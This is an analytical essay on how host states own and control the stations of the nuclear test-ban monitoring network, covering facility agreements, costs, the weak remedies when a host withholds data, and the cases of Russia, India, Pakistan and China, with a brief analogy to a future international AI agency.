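# Host-State Control over the Nuclear Test-Ban Monitoring Network, and What It Implies for an International AI Agency

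## The test-ban treaty and its monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. States check compliance using a worldwide network of sensors, the International Monitoring System (IMS). The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna coordinates the network and analyses its data, but each station belongs to a state, called its host, which is usually the state where the station stands. The CTBTO therefore depends for its data on the same governments whose conduct the data concern. An international AI agency that relied on tests by national institutes would depend on governments in a comparable way, so the network's record is relevant beyond nuclear arms control.

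### The ban and the nine missing ratifications

Article I prohibits each party from carrying out any nuclear explosion, including weapon tests, and requires it to prevent anyone else from carrying one out in a place it governs or controls. CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) contains the full text, along with the founding resolution of the body that now runs the monitoring network. The ban includes explosions for peaceful purposes and applies underground, under water, in the atmosphere and in space. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) points out that the treaty sets no minimum size, so an explosion equal to one tonne of TNT is as much a breach as one equal to a million tonnes.

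The United Nations General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996, and 71 states signed it on the day it opened for signature. It becomes binding 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, which held the final negotiations, and had nuclear power or research reactors according to lists of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The rule prevents the treaty from binding some of the 44 while others stay out, but it also allows any one of them to block the treaty from taking effect.

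The treaty still lacks nine required ratifications, those of China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, according to a July 2026 factsheet (CTBTO, 2026). India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed the treaty. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it. Russia signed and ratified it, then revoked its ratification in 2023 (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's explainer *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, Moscow wanted to have the same status as the United States.

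Elsewhere support is close to universal, with 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. Tonga ratified most recently, in July 2026, but this did not bring entry into force any closer because Tonga is not on the Annex 2 list. The states that have ratified hold regular conferences on how to speed up entry into force. These conferences decide by consensus, and the treaty gives them no power to waive the requirement that all 44 Annex 2 states ratify.

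A signature still carries some weight. In an interview with Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, the CTBTO's Executive Secretary, Robert Floyd, argued that signing already commits a state to the treaty's aims, and that 188 states have in this sense promised not to test. State practice fits his reading fairly well, since only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon this century. But a signature does not activate the treaty's procedures for resolving suspicions that a state has tested.

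### What the Preparatory Commission may do meanwhile

The permanent CTBTO will be established only when the treaty enters into force. The organization that now uses the name consists of a Preparatory Commission, which the signatories created in November 1996, and a provisional technical secretariat (the Secretariat) of nearly 300 people. Every signatory is a member of the Commission, including China, Iran, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed and are not members. The Commission seeks consensus, but if it can't reach one, a two-thirds majority can decide matters of substance.

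Its mandate is to have the verification system ready on the day the treaty takes effect. It may build and test the network, operate it provisionally, negotiate agreements with host states, write the operating manuals and train inspectors. Its members' contributions fund a yearly budget of about 130 million dollars. The sensors and the data centre have operated for years, but the two political organs that would act on their findings, a Conference of all parties and an Executive Council of 51 states, do not exist.

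### Four ways of detecting an explosion

The finished network will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, for a total of 337 facilities in 89 countries. The stations use four technologies. The table shows the network's status at the end of 2025, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Type of facility | What it detects | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves in the ground, with data sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
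| Auxiliary seismic | Waves in the ground, with data sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at 40 sites, noble gases | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratory | Radioactivity in samples from the stations | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

Seismic stations are the main means of detecting underground tests. An explosion in rock sends out waves that seismometers can record thousands of kilometres away, and analysts locate the source from the arrival times at several stations. Water carries sound so efficiently that eleven hydroacoustic stations can cover all the oceans. Six of them use hydrophones, which are underwater microphones. The other five, called T-phase stations, are on land and record the vibrations that ocean sound causes when it reaches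 the coast. Infrasound stations detect explosions in the atmosphere by recording sound too low for humans to hear.

All of these instruments measure a release of energy. Their readings can show when and where an event occurred and roughly how large it was, but earthquakes and mining blasts release energy too. Analysts can often distinguish these from a nuclear explosion by the shape of the signal, though this gets harder as the event gets smaller. Radionuclide stations instead sample the air for particles and gases that a nuclear explosion produces, and the ratio of one such substance to another can help distinguish an explosion from other sources.

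This evidence has its own weaknesses. An underground test yields no sample unless something escapes from the rock and the wind carries it to a station. Noble gases escape more easily than particles, so 40 of the 80 stations are to measure them. But natural and man-made sources also produce a background of these gases. By the end of 2025 the Secretariat had certified 26 of the 40 noble gas systems.

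The seismic network has two tiers. Under the treaty's Protocol, the 50 primary stations must continuously send the data used to detect events to Vienna, while the 120 auxiliary stations must supply data on request. After the primary stations detect an event, analysts can request recordings from auxiliary stations closer to it to locate it more precisely.

### From the sensor to the member states

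When someone sets off an explosion deep underground, the waves reach a primary seismic station some minutes later. Equipment there records the ground's movement digitally and adds a digital signature, which the Secretariat can later use to check whether anyone has changed the record (authentication).

The record then travels to Vienna, either directly or through a national data centre, an institution of the host state that collects the output of the country's stations and forwards it. The Protocol allows both routes. The choice matters because on the second route the record passes through a government's own computers before it reaches the CTBTO.

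To send data internationally, the Secretariat maintains a closed network of satellite, land and broadband links that reaches more than 100 countries and territories. Eight signatories manage part of it locally, according to the CTBTO's background document.

The data go to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna, which is part of the Secretariat. Software searches the data for signals and groups those that seem to have a common origin. Analysts then review the results. The IDC publishes lists of signals and bulletins of events, with estimates of each event's location and time and the uncertainty of each estimate. It also applies a standard screening procedure, which marks events that look like natural phenomena or non-nuclear human activity and scores how well each event fits the criteria.

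According to the CTBTO's factsheet, all signatories receive the location, magnitude, time and depth of a suspected nuclear explosion within hours. Any radionuclide evidence comes later, because the air has to reach a monitoring station and samples take time to collect and measure. If a sample needs a closer look, a laboratory analyses it and reports to the IDC.

Member states are entitled to the raw data as well as the finished bulletins. Governments with good seismologists can repeat the analysis and add what they know from their own satellites or sensors, and others can ask the IDC for expert help, which is free within reason. This access protects members against biased or careless analysis in Vienna, but much less against problems with the data at the monitoring stations, since every member works from the same recordings.

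### How complete the network is and how small an explosion it can detect

As of 17 February 2026, 307 of the 337 facilities were certified (CTBTO, 2026). Certification is the Secretariat's formal finding that a station meets the technical specifications and performance criteria. IS54, an infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica, received its certificate on 5 October 2026, according to University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. That would bring the total to at least 308, if no other facility has lost its certificate since February.

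The number of certified stations is only a rough guide to how well the network works. IS54 began sending data in March 2026, seven months before its certification, so an uncertified station may already be useful. All eleven hydroacoustic stations were certified by the end of 2025, yet the network first achieved full hydroacoustic coverage in July 2026, after the repair of HA08 North. A better measure of a station's contribution is its data availability, the share of its expected data that reaches Vienna in usable form.

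States ultimately want to know how small an explosion the network would catch, which is usually expressed as a detection threshold. The CTBTO says the network can currently identify events consistent with a nuclear explosion if the yield is about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Floyd told Chernenko that the designers had aimed for 1,000 tonnes. For comparison, the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15,000 tonnes.

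The threshold applies to the whole world, so it reflects the places where coverage is poorest. It can be lower near a dense group of quiet stations. Sensors may also record an event below the threshold without giving analysts enough data to determine what it was. In June 2020 the network registered two very small seismic events in western China, twelve seconds apart, and Floyd said in February 2026 that the data alone did not allow a confident assessment of their cause.

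The 500-tonne figure is the CTBTO's own, and the evidence for it is limited. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, including the smallest, as Floyd emphasizes in *Less testing was a choice*. But those tests all took place in one country with a well-known test site, and detecting declared tests doesn't show how many undeclared ones the network has missed. Floyd also concedes that the IMS will never register yields close to zero, however much the technology improves. Because the treaty bans nuclear tests of any size, some violations would always be too small for the network to detect.

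### Who may judge, and who may inspect

The treaty's drafters did not expect sensors to close that gap, and also provided for consultation and clarification between states, on-site inspections, and confidence-building measures such as voluntary notice of large chemical explosions. None of these is available as a treaty procedure until the treaty enters into force.

On-site inspection is the most powerful of the treaty's verification measures. Any party will be able to request one, based on IMS data, its own lawfully obtained technical information, or both. The Executive Council must then decide within 96 hours, and approval requires the votes of at least 30 of its 51 members. The inspectors must arrive within six days of the request and may search up to 1,000 square kilometres. The inspected state has to let them in, although it may shield sensitive sites unrelated to the inspection. For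 now, the Secretariat can only rehearse inspections. In 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised one in Namibia, using a fictional nuclear test and planted evidence.

The Secretariat has no authority to declare a state in breach, either now or after the treaty enters into force. It collects, processes and reports data. The Protocol leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the states, and the screening procedure only compares an event with agreed criteria. Until the treaty is in force, each government draws its own conclusions. After that, the Executive Council will take up suspected violations, and the Conference may suspend a state's rights or recommend collective measures.

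The division of roles appeals to states that would never accept a verdict from international officials. But if the Secretariat cannot judge and nobody can inspect, the stations' recordings are nearly all the CTBTO has to offer, and the host state handles them first. A host can reduce their value in three ways. It can withhold a station by refusing to set it up or delaying its certification. It can also withhold data from a working station, or alter the data before they reach Vienna.

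## Who owns a station and what its host owes

Hosts have this control because Article IV, paragraph 17 of the treaty provides that the responsible states own and operate the stations, although it puts the monitoring network under the authority of the Secretariat. A state can be responsible for a station outside its territory, as the United States is at Palmer Station in Antarctica. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, a copy of the American government's analysis of the treaty, adds that states outside the treaty may host stations.

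The Secretariat's authority is mostly to set standards and check performance. It writes the operating manuals, subject to the Executive Council's approval, and its data centre must notify those responsible at once when a station falls below the agreed level. Article IV also instructs the Secretariat to "ensure" that the network operates, but gives it no means of doing so against a host's will. If a station breaks down, the head of the Secretariat can arrange temporary cover for a year, renewable for another, but only if the states directly affected agree and the Council approves. Moving a station or making another state responsible for it requires the same agreement, so a host can in effect veto its own replacement.

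### Why the negotiators left stations in national hands

The states that negotiated the treaty between 1994 and 1996 don't seem to have argued much about ownership. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a detailed history from the time, lists the main disputes over verification as the choice of technologies, the use of national intelligence, the rules for on-site inspections, how much analysis the data centre should provide, and cost. Delegations also negotiated over the number and location of stations, but the history's account of the network mentions no proposal for an international body to own them. Any explanation for this has to be inferred from what states said about other matters.

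Cost is probably one reason the hosts own the stations. According to the American analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators knew that many countries already ran seismic stations and exchanged the recordings for scientific purposes. Under Article II, the CTBTO is to use existing facilities where appropriate. Upgrading an existing station costs less than building an international one beside it, and few governments would have handed over an observatory they were already using.

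Fear of intrusion probably mattered as well. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and others worried that on-site inspections could become a cover for harassment or for spying on their military facilities. A permanent foreign installation would have raised the same worry constantly. The treaty reflects this concern by requiring verification to fully respect states' sovereignty and to be as unintrusive as its purpose allows.

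China and Pakistan argued until the end for a dedicated satellite network, which would have reduced dependence on hosts because no government on the ground could have shut off its sensors. The majority did not want to pay for it. China objected that a few rich states controlled the best intelligence, a concern that had little to do with hosts. It considered the IMS "relatively objective and just" by comparison. This assumes that recordings from a national station become international once they pass through Vienna. Judging by this history, delegations worried a good deal about who would see and interpret the data, and much less about who would control the sensor.

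Hosting can also improve a state's chance of a seat on the Executive Council. Each region fills at least a third of its seats with states that have relevant nuclear capabilities, and the number of IMS facilities a state hosts is one of the criteria. The Acronym Institute reports that this arrangement satisfied most of the governments that wanted an assured seat, including the five recognized nuclear powers.

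### What the treaty requires of a host

Article IV, paragraph 3, requires each party to cooperate in verification through its National Authority, the office it designates for dealing with the CTBTO. This includes establishing the necessary facilities and communications and providing data from its IMS stations.

The Protocol sets stricter rules for sending data from seismic stations than from other types. Primary seismic stations must send data without interruption, and auxiliary ones must send it immediately on request. Radionuclide, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations must send data only "in accordance with agreed procedures", which leaves the details to the operating manuals. This matters in the Russian case because the stations that stopped sending data in August 2019 were radionuclide stations.

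Two other paragraphs of Article IV are relevant to a host that wants to withhold data. Paragraph 6 forbids parties to interfere with the verification system but preserves their right to protect sensitive places unrelated to the treaty. Paragraph 7 gives each party the right to take measures to prevent the disclosure of confidential information unrelated to the treaty. A radionuclide station, however, cannot limit what it collects to material relevant to the treaty. It may collect traces of a reactor leak or a failed weapons experiment along with anything a nuclear explosion has released. A host could therefore claim that switching the station off for a week is a measure to protect unrelated secrets.

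The treaty doesn't spell out how far this argument goes, but the narrower reading of paragraph 7 is more convincing. The American analysis describes the paragraph as covering measures a state "deems necessary", which would leave much of the decision to the host. But paragraph 8 requires all necessary measures to protect the confidentiality of information obtained during verification, and that rule makes most sense if sensitive data reach the CTBTO and are protected there. A right to cut off any station that might record something embarrassing would also leave very little of the duty to provide data.

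Hosts must also give the Secretariat access to a facility to check the equipment and communication links, and must agree to the changes needed to meet the requirements (Protocol, Part I, paragraph 4). The Secretariat can examine and advise under this provision, but it cannot stay and run the station.

### Facility agreements

The Protocol leaves the practical terms to agreements or other arrangements between the CTBTO and each host. These are especially important now because they can bind a state before the treaty does. The standard template, CTBTO's *Draft Agreement/Arrangement* (2022), has 22 short articles and a signature page with the year 2002.

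Under its central clause, the government "shall transmit" data recorded by any of its facilities to the data centre in Vienna. The host must also maintain the station, supply power and radio frequencies, guard the site and calibrate the instruments. When something goes wrong, it must tell the CTBTO what the problem is and how long the repair should take. It must keep data and samples for at least seven days. These duties begin once the Secretariat has certified the station and the Commission has adopted a budget for running it.

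The template gives the host considerable control over visits. The host and the CTBTO must consult at least 14 days before a team arrives. The host may inspect the team's equipment and refuse individual members, although the CTBTO may propose others. The CTBTO can then enter the station under procedures agreed with the host. A host can follow these rules and still take weeks to admit anyone, while a signal of interest may last minutes and a radioactive trace a few days.

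If the parties disagree, they must consult, and if consultation fails, either may ask the Commission for "advice and assistance". The template provides for no arbitration, deadline or penalty, and it has no withdrawal clause. An agreement on these terms stays in force until the treaty has taken effect and the host has concluded a new agreement with the permanent organization.

According to the CTBTO's *Facility Agreements*, a status list for 2026, 42 of the 89 hosts have an agreement in force. These states host about 55 per cent of all IMS facilities. Another nine have signed an agreement but not completed their domestic procedures. The remaining 38, with 39 per cent of the facilities, have not signed one. India, which refused to have stations on its territory, is not among the 89 hosts.

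The states without an agreement include China, Iran, Pakistan and Egypt, but also the United States, Germany, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland, so the lack of an agreement is weak evidence of a government's attitude to the test ban. Agreements can also take years to enter into force after signature. Israel's was signed in 2004 and took effect in 2014, while Cameroon's, signed in 2006, is still not in force.

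Many hosts without a facility agreement evidently have some other arrangement, which the Protocol allows. In its annual report for 2005, CTBTO (2022) stated that it had "appropriate legal arrangements" in 84 countries, twice the number with facility agreements in force today. These other arrangements may well commit hosts to less than the template does, for instance by covering a site survey or an installation but not years of data.

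### Who pays

The CTBTO bears most of the costs, under paragraphs 19 to 22 of Article IV. Its share depends on the type of station.

| Cost | Primary seismic, radionuclide, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations | Auxiliary seismic stations |
|---|---|---|
| Building a new station | CTBTO | CTBTO, where no suitable station exists |
| Upgrading an existing station | CTBTO | CTBTO |
| Routine operation and maintenance | CTBTO | Host, apart from the cost of supplying required data |
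| Authenticating the data | CTBTO | CTBTO |
| Sending the data to Vienna | CTBTO | CTBTO |

A host may pay for construction or upgrades itself and deduct the cost from its contribution to the CTBTO. It can deduct no more than half of its contribution in any year, but it can spread the deduction over several years. A state that spent $1 million on a station and owed $400,000 a year could deduct $200,000 a year and recover its money after five years. With the Executive Council's approval, a host can also share the deduction with another state.

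Under the treaty, the CTBTO pays for the stations in the table's first column only if it and the state have agreed that the facility will provide data. This gives the CTBTO some influence over a government that wants a station but cannot afford one, but much less once the station exists. Under the template, equipment for permanent installation becomes the host's property as soon as it enters the country, so the CTBTO cannot take it back. The CTBTO could conceivably stop paying for electricity and repairs at a station that sends no data, but an unmaintained station would be of no use to anyone if the host later decided to send data.

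### Remedies once the treaty is in force

Article II, paragraph 48 requires the Secretariat to inform the Executive Council promptly of any problem that obstructs its work and that consultations with the state concerned have failed to resolve. A persistent failure to send data would seem to qualify. The Secretariat only has to report that it cannot do its work, and need not accuse anyone of breaking the treaty.

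Any party may then raise a concern about compliance under paragraph 41. The Council consults the states involved and can ask the host to fix the problem within a set time. If that doesn't work, it can notify all parties, take the matter to the Conference, or recommend measures under Article V. Asking a host to restore its data is presumably a matter of substance, which would require two-thirds of all Council members, or 34 votes. An on-site inspection requires only 30, so the formal threshold would be lower for sending inspectors into a country than for asking it to restore its data.

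Under Article V, the Conference may restrict or suspend the rights of a party that ignores such a request. Those rights include access to other countries' data, so a government that cut off its own stations could lose that access. This would be a fitting penalty, but it would hurt a small state much more than a large one with its own satellites and seismic arrays. The same article lets the Conference recommend collective measures, such as sanctions, but only where a breach of the treaty's basic obligations may damage the treaty's purpose. Those obligations are set out in Article I and concern nuclear explosions, so the provision probably wouldn't cover a host that only withheld data. The treaty also bars the other parties from expelling the host.

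All of these steps end with a request or a loss of privileges. None of them makes the station transmit.

### Whether sending data is voluntary today

The duties in Article IV apply to "States Parties", and the treaty has none because it is not in force. Even governments that have ratified it have no duties yet under paragraph 3 or the Protocol. The bodies that would hear a complaint do not exist yet either. For now, any legal duty to send data must come from another source, such as an agreement with the CTBTO or the general law of treaties.

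Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, claimed to the news agency Interfax in August 2019 that sending data was "strictly voluntary for any country". Several Russian radionuclide stations had stopped transmitting after an explosion at a missile test site. Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, quotes this statement and Ryabkov's remark that the CTBTO's mandate does not cover weapons development.

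His position is defensible. The treaty does not yet bind anyone, and its drafters knew it would not during the preparatory period. CTBTO (2025) itself describes IMS data as something states will receive to check compliance "after entry into force". If the treaty already obliged hosts to transmit data, the CTBTO would not have needed to negotiate separate agreements with them. Fewer than half of the hosts have such an agreement in force. The August 2019 explosion was also not a nuclear test, so Russia could argue that it had no reason to give 184 governments information about an unrelated military project.

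The decisions that established the Preparatory Commission give Ryabkov's position some further support. The founding resolution, reproduced in CTBTO (2022), and its accompanying text instruct the Commission to carry out the preparatory tasks described earlier. They do not order any government to transmit data, so it is hard to argue that membership of the Commission alone creates a duty to do so.

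But the claim does not hold "for any country". A government may decline a facility agreement, but once it accepts one, it is bound by it. CTBTO explains that hosts with these agreements undertake to transmit data even before the treaty enters into force. This is also the only sensible reading of the template, since the agreement is meant to apply during the preparatory period and be replaced by a new one afterwards. Its transmission clause covers all data that a facility records, with no exception for data about accidents, missiles or anything else outside the treaty's subject.

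Russia signed such an agreement on 22 March 2005 and applied it provisionally from the same day, as CTBTO's *Russian Federation signs Facility Agreement* records. Both houses of parliament approved it in late 2006, according to Interfax's *Putin signs law on ratification of IMS facilities agreement* (2006), and President Putin signed the ratification law that December. It entered into force on 27 December 2006 and covers all 32 Russian facilities, according to CTBTO. The United Nations lists it in volume 2900 of its treaty series. These are the formalities of a binding international agreement, and a government would have had little reason to complete them if it meant only to cooperate voluntarily.

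The Russian agreement is not a word-for-word copy of the template, so its clause on transmission may be worded differently. Its rules on entry into force, for example, are in Article 24, while the template has only 22 articles. A lawyer could also argue that continuous service is not yet due because the template says facilities shall be "provisionally operated, as necessary", but this argument is weak, since the phrase concerns how the host operates the station and does not appear in the clause on sending data. Only the exact wording of the Russian agreement could settle the point.

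Russia's conduct did not fit Ryabkov's claim very well. Webb reports that Russian officials had told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". A government that considered itself free to stop transmitting did not need a technical excuse. The explanation is more like what a host would give if it had a duty to report faults, although the officials may just have been polite.

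General treaty law adds a weaker constraint. Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it takes effect. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has consented to be bound has a similar duty, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed".

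In 2019 Russia belonged to the second group, because it had ratified the test ban. It could have pointed out that the treaty had still not entered into force after 23 years, which most people would call an undue delay. The more basic difficulty is that a short gap in data from a few stations hardly defeats the purpose of a ban on nuclear explosions. Conducting a test would defeat it, and dismantling a large part of the network might, since the preamble describes the goal as an effectively verifiable test ban. Article 18 would therefore help most in an extreme case and is of little use against an outage of a few days.

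Ryabkov was right about the treaty but very probably wrong about Russia. "Voluntary" is a fair description of the law for a host with neither a facility agreement nor a comparable arrangement. It is not accurate for the 42 hosts with an agreement in force, unless their texts depart from the template on its most important clause. In practice, the position of the two groups differs little, because a host that breaks its agreement faces consultations and then perhaps a discussion in a Commission of which it may be a member.

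### Russia after its withdrawal of ratification

Russia revoked its ratification of the treaty in November 2023, which was an unusual test of these rules. A month later, the Secretariat certified the last Russian facility. Russia's segment is now complete and makes up nearly a tenth of the whole network, with six primary and 13 auxiliary seismic stations, eight radionuclide stations, four infrasound stations and one laboratory.

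The completion was a weaker gesture than its timing suggests, because the physical work came before the revocation and only the certificate came after it. The last station, AS92 at Yuzhno-Sakhalinsk in the Russian Far East, had been a project for 13 years, according to CTBTO's *Russian Federation completes IMS segment*. Construction started in May 2021 and stopped four months later because of a permit problem over tree felling. It resumed in May 2023, then paused again while workers moved some rare plants, and the installation was complete in August. The certification does show that Moscow did not use its change of policy to block a station that was ready.

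The project's Russian partner was the Special Monitoring Service of the Ministry of Defence, and a colonel-general had signed the facility agreement. Staff who look after a station may therefore answer to the ministry whose activities the station could record. The treaty allows this, since paragraph 17 leaves the choice of operator entirely to the host.

Russia's handling of the data afterwards is a better indication of its policy. In his 2026 interview with Chernenko, Floyd said that Russia runs its stations and sends the data to Vienna. He had visited the Sakhalin station earlier that year and praised the competence and responsibility of the Russian specialists. His account is first-hand, but his organization depends on Russian goodwill and he was speaking to a Russian newspaper. It also doesn't establish how complete the data from each station are.

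Russia's revocation of its ratification had limited legal effect. The facility agreement is a separate instrument, which the Russian parliament ratified separately, and the template doesn't make an agreement depend on ratification of the treaty. Israel, which has never ratified the treaty, has a facility agreement in force. Russia also remains a signatory, and its stated reason for the revocation, parity with the United States, is not a declaration that it will never join. The duty that Article 18 places on signatories therefore still applies. In one respect it is now stricter for Russia, because the exception for undue delay protects only states that have consented to be bound.

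Russia's record since 2023 suggests that a host's cooperation does not depend closely on its formal commitment to the treaty. The United States and China host stations without having ratified, while Russia's ratification and its facility agreement were both in force when its stations stopped transmitting in 2019. Moscow may keep transmitting now because it values the other members' data, its standing in Vienna or parity with Washington. The Russian government could still change its policy and stop sending data from its 32 facilities, and nobody in Vienna can enforce the facility agreement.

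## Refusing or delaying a station

A host state can keep data out of the network from the start by never letting a station open. At the end of 2025, 28 monitoring stations and two laboratories were still uncertified. Of the stations, CTBTO listed eight as installed, two as under construction, five as in early contract talks and 13 as not started. Because these categories track only progress, a station listed as "not started" may be one that the government has refused, one that officials keep putting off, or one at a site that nobody can safely reach.

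### How a station gets its certificate

The Secretariat's own procedure, *Procedures for IMS station certification* (1999), is four pages long and has limited distribution, according to a United Nations library record. *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations*, by Herrington, Rembold and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, describes in more detail how the process worked around 2000. Sandia helped American operators get their stations certified.

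An annex to the treaty's Protocol assigns stations to states and usually gives coordinates. The first step in setting up a station is to survey the site and secure the right to use it. The operator must supply the survey, maps with the position of every sensor, and papers showing who owns or leases the land and under what restrictions. A government can delay this step for years without refusing anything, by withholding permission for the survey, leaving a lease unsigned, or offering a site so noisy that the Secretariat has to ask for another.

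The equipment then has to cross a border. In 2025 the CTBTO delivered 350 shipments to 63 host countries, and it describes swift customs clearance as essential. Facility agreements exempt these shipments from taxes and duties. Without such an agreement, customs can hold a shipment for months without any official breaking the rules. The CTBTO counts a station as installed once it has been designed, built and equipped, and testing can begin.

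During the test period, which lasts at least three months at some stations, the station sends data to a data centre. Staff check the data for outages, gaps and spikes and calculate their availability. According to the University of Alaska Fairbanks, the network requires each station to be online at least 98 per cent of the time, which would allow less than two days of outage in three months. The host must let the data leave the country throughout the test period. It can stall by interrupting the transmission or by altering the equipment, since a change of configuration may delay the evaluation.

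For the assessment, the host compiles a manual on the station, covering everything from sensor noise to staff experience, and a team from the Secretariat visits. The Secretariat's specified tests include cutting the power, removing the satellite time signal, and changing the station's digital keys by remote command. Afterwards the team sends the host a formal list of issues. Some require action before certification, while others are recommendations, requests for information or corrections to the documents. The two sides correspond until the team is satisfied. The team then makes a recommendation to a certification group within the Secretariat, which decides whether to certify the station.

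Herrington and colleagues mention no deadline for the host's replies, and they show that the host does much of the preparation. Sandia tested the American equipment and rehearsed the whole visit before the Secretariat's team arrived. A government that is in no hurry can leave the manual unwritten, which leaves the Secretariat with nothing to assess.

A host can still cause delays after all its stations are certified. If the CTBTO bears the running costs for a station's type, the Secretariat and the operator conclude a contract for running it after certification, and the host can hold out over the price or the scope of the work. The Secretariat also reviews a station's certification again when the station undergoes a major change, such as the replacement of old equipment. In 2025 the CTBTO worked on 62 replacement and renovation projects at certified facilities, all of which require this review.

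### What separates refusal, stalling and hardship

The length of a delay is weak evidence of its cause. France had the money, engineers and political reasons to finish its part of the network. Yet its atomic energy commission did not build the last French station, an infrasound array in deep forest on Guadeloupe, until 2019, and the Secretariat certified it in November 2020 (Philippe and Carre, 2021). Russia received its last certificate in December 2023 and the United States in October 2026.

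A refusal is usually easy to establish because the government announces it. Stalling is harder to prove, since the host will say it is making progress and may be making some. The best evidence of stalling is a working station whose readings reach the host's own scientists but not the monitoring organization in Vienna, because neither terrain nor a lack of money can then be the main explanation. The host's other stations are also useful evidence, since a government that has completed several similar ones evidently knows how to complete another.

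A host's lack of money rarely explains an unbuilt station, because the CTBTO pays for construction. It matters more for auxiliary seismic stations, whose hosts must pay for routine operation. The CTBTO calls this a significant challenge for developing countries whose stations are not part of a larger network with its own maintenance programme. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have given support, and two Indonesian stations resumed operations in 2025. If a station recovers once someone else pays, its host probably wanted it to work. Some stations may also wait because the Secretariat has put others first, since the Commission adopted a budget with no nominal growth for 2026 and 2027.

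When war delays a station, there is usually evidence of the war outside the monitoring network. The Protocol places a radionuclide station at Misrata in Libya and two stations at Bangui in the Central African Republic, and both cities have seen heavy fighting since 1996. The fighting would be enough to explain a delay there while it lasted. If work did not restart after the fighting ended, the host's policy would become a more plausible cause.

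None of this evidence is conclusive. A host may also have real difficulties at one site and deliberately delay work at another, so judging each station makes more sense than judging each country.

### India's refusal and Pakistan's unbuilt stations

India is the clearest case of refusal. On 20 June 1996, eight days before the deadline for the negotiations, its ambassador Arundhati Ghose told the Conference on Disarmament that India would not sign the treaty. She cited national security, according to Outlook India's *In Isolation Ward Again*. The United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996) records that the Indian and Iranian representatives both complained that morning that the draft no longer seemed to be comprehensive or to aim at worldwide nuclear disarmament.

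Six days later India withdrew its stations from the planned network. In August the foreign minister, Gujral (1996), explained the government's position to parliament in *Statement Re*. India had wanted a treaty that ended the refinement of nuclear weapons and committed the nuclear powers to abolish them within a fixed time. In his view the draft did neither and served the nuclear powers' wish to keep their "nuclear hegemony". India would also oppose any wording that placed a direct or indirect obligation on it.

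India withdrew its stations because it was rejecting the treaty. Gujral did not complain about the stations themselves, including their cost, their intrusiveness or what they might record, so better terms for hosts would probably not have changed India's decision. India may also have hoped that a country without stations would be easier to leave out of the rule on entry into force. According to Gujral, the negotiators introduced the text of Article XIV two days later, on 28 June. Under that article, India is one of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force.

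The Protocol's station lists still have placeholders where the Indian stations would have been. India does not appear in the lists in the text that CTBTO publishes. Four entries, for a primary seismic station (PS20), an auxiliary seismic station (AS39), a radionuclide station (RN35) and an infrasound station (IS28), have no state, place or coordinates, only the words "to be determined". The lists are in alphabetical order by state, and each placeholder falls where India would. In the auxiliary list, for example, it comes between Iceland and Indonesia.

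The planned total of 337 facilities therefore includes four for which no state is responsible. The network cannot grow beyond 333 unless India changes its mind or the member states agree to put these stations elsewhere. The blank entries are a diplomatic response to India's refusal, since they neither assign it a duty nor concede that the stations are unnecessary.

Pakistan is harder to classify. The Protocol makes it responsible for a primary seismic array at Pari (PS29) and an infrasound station at Rahimyar Khan (IS38). According to *Arms Control and Disarmament*, from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the country voted for the treaty in 1996, supports its purposes and will not be the first in South Asia to resume testing. But Pakistan has never signed the treaty, and it takes part in the Preparatory Commission as an observer, as CTBTO's *Spreading the word* also notes.

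Under Lassina Zerbo, Floyd's predecessor, the CTBTO described Pakistan's interest in the monitoring technology as a favourable setting for establishing the two stations, so it evidently still hoped to build them. Pakistan hasn't signed the treaty, but that isn't an absolute legal obstacle, because the treaty lets states outside it host stations. The political obstacle is probably India. Pakistan has proposed a joint moratorium with India on testing and defines its own restraint by reference to South Asia, so it is unlikely to accept monitoring that India has refused. Pakistan has in effect withheld both stations without ever announcing a refusal. It could easily show that it means to host them by inviting a survey team.

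### China's 11 stations and laboratory

The Protocol assigns China two primary and four auxiliary seismic stations, three radionuclide stations, two infrasound stations and a laboratory. Until 2013 none of the stations was connected to the data centre in Vienna, according to CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014). By January 2014 nine of the 11 were complete, and the CTBTO expected a tenth, the infrasound station at Kunming, to be completed that year.

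At least one of them had been working for some time. In December 2016 the operator of the radionuclide station at Lanzhou said it had detected radioactivity from the Fukushima accident in 2011, and that its data had helped to inform the local population. CTBTO's *First station certified in China* (2016) presents this as proof that the station is useful. It is also good evidence that China was withholding data, since the authorities in Gansu province had readings almost three years before the CTBTO began receiving data from China. The station may have lacked a secure link or approved equipment in 2011, but China had already had 15 years to arrange them with the Secretariat, and other hosts had done so.

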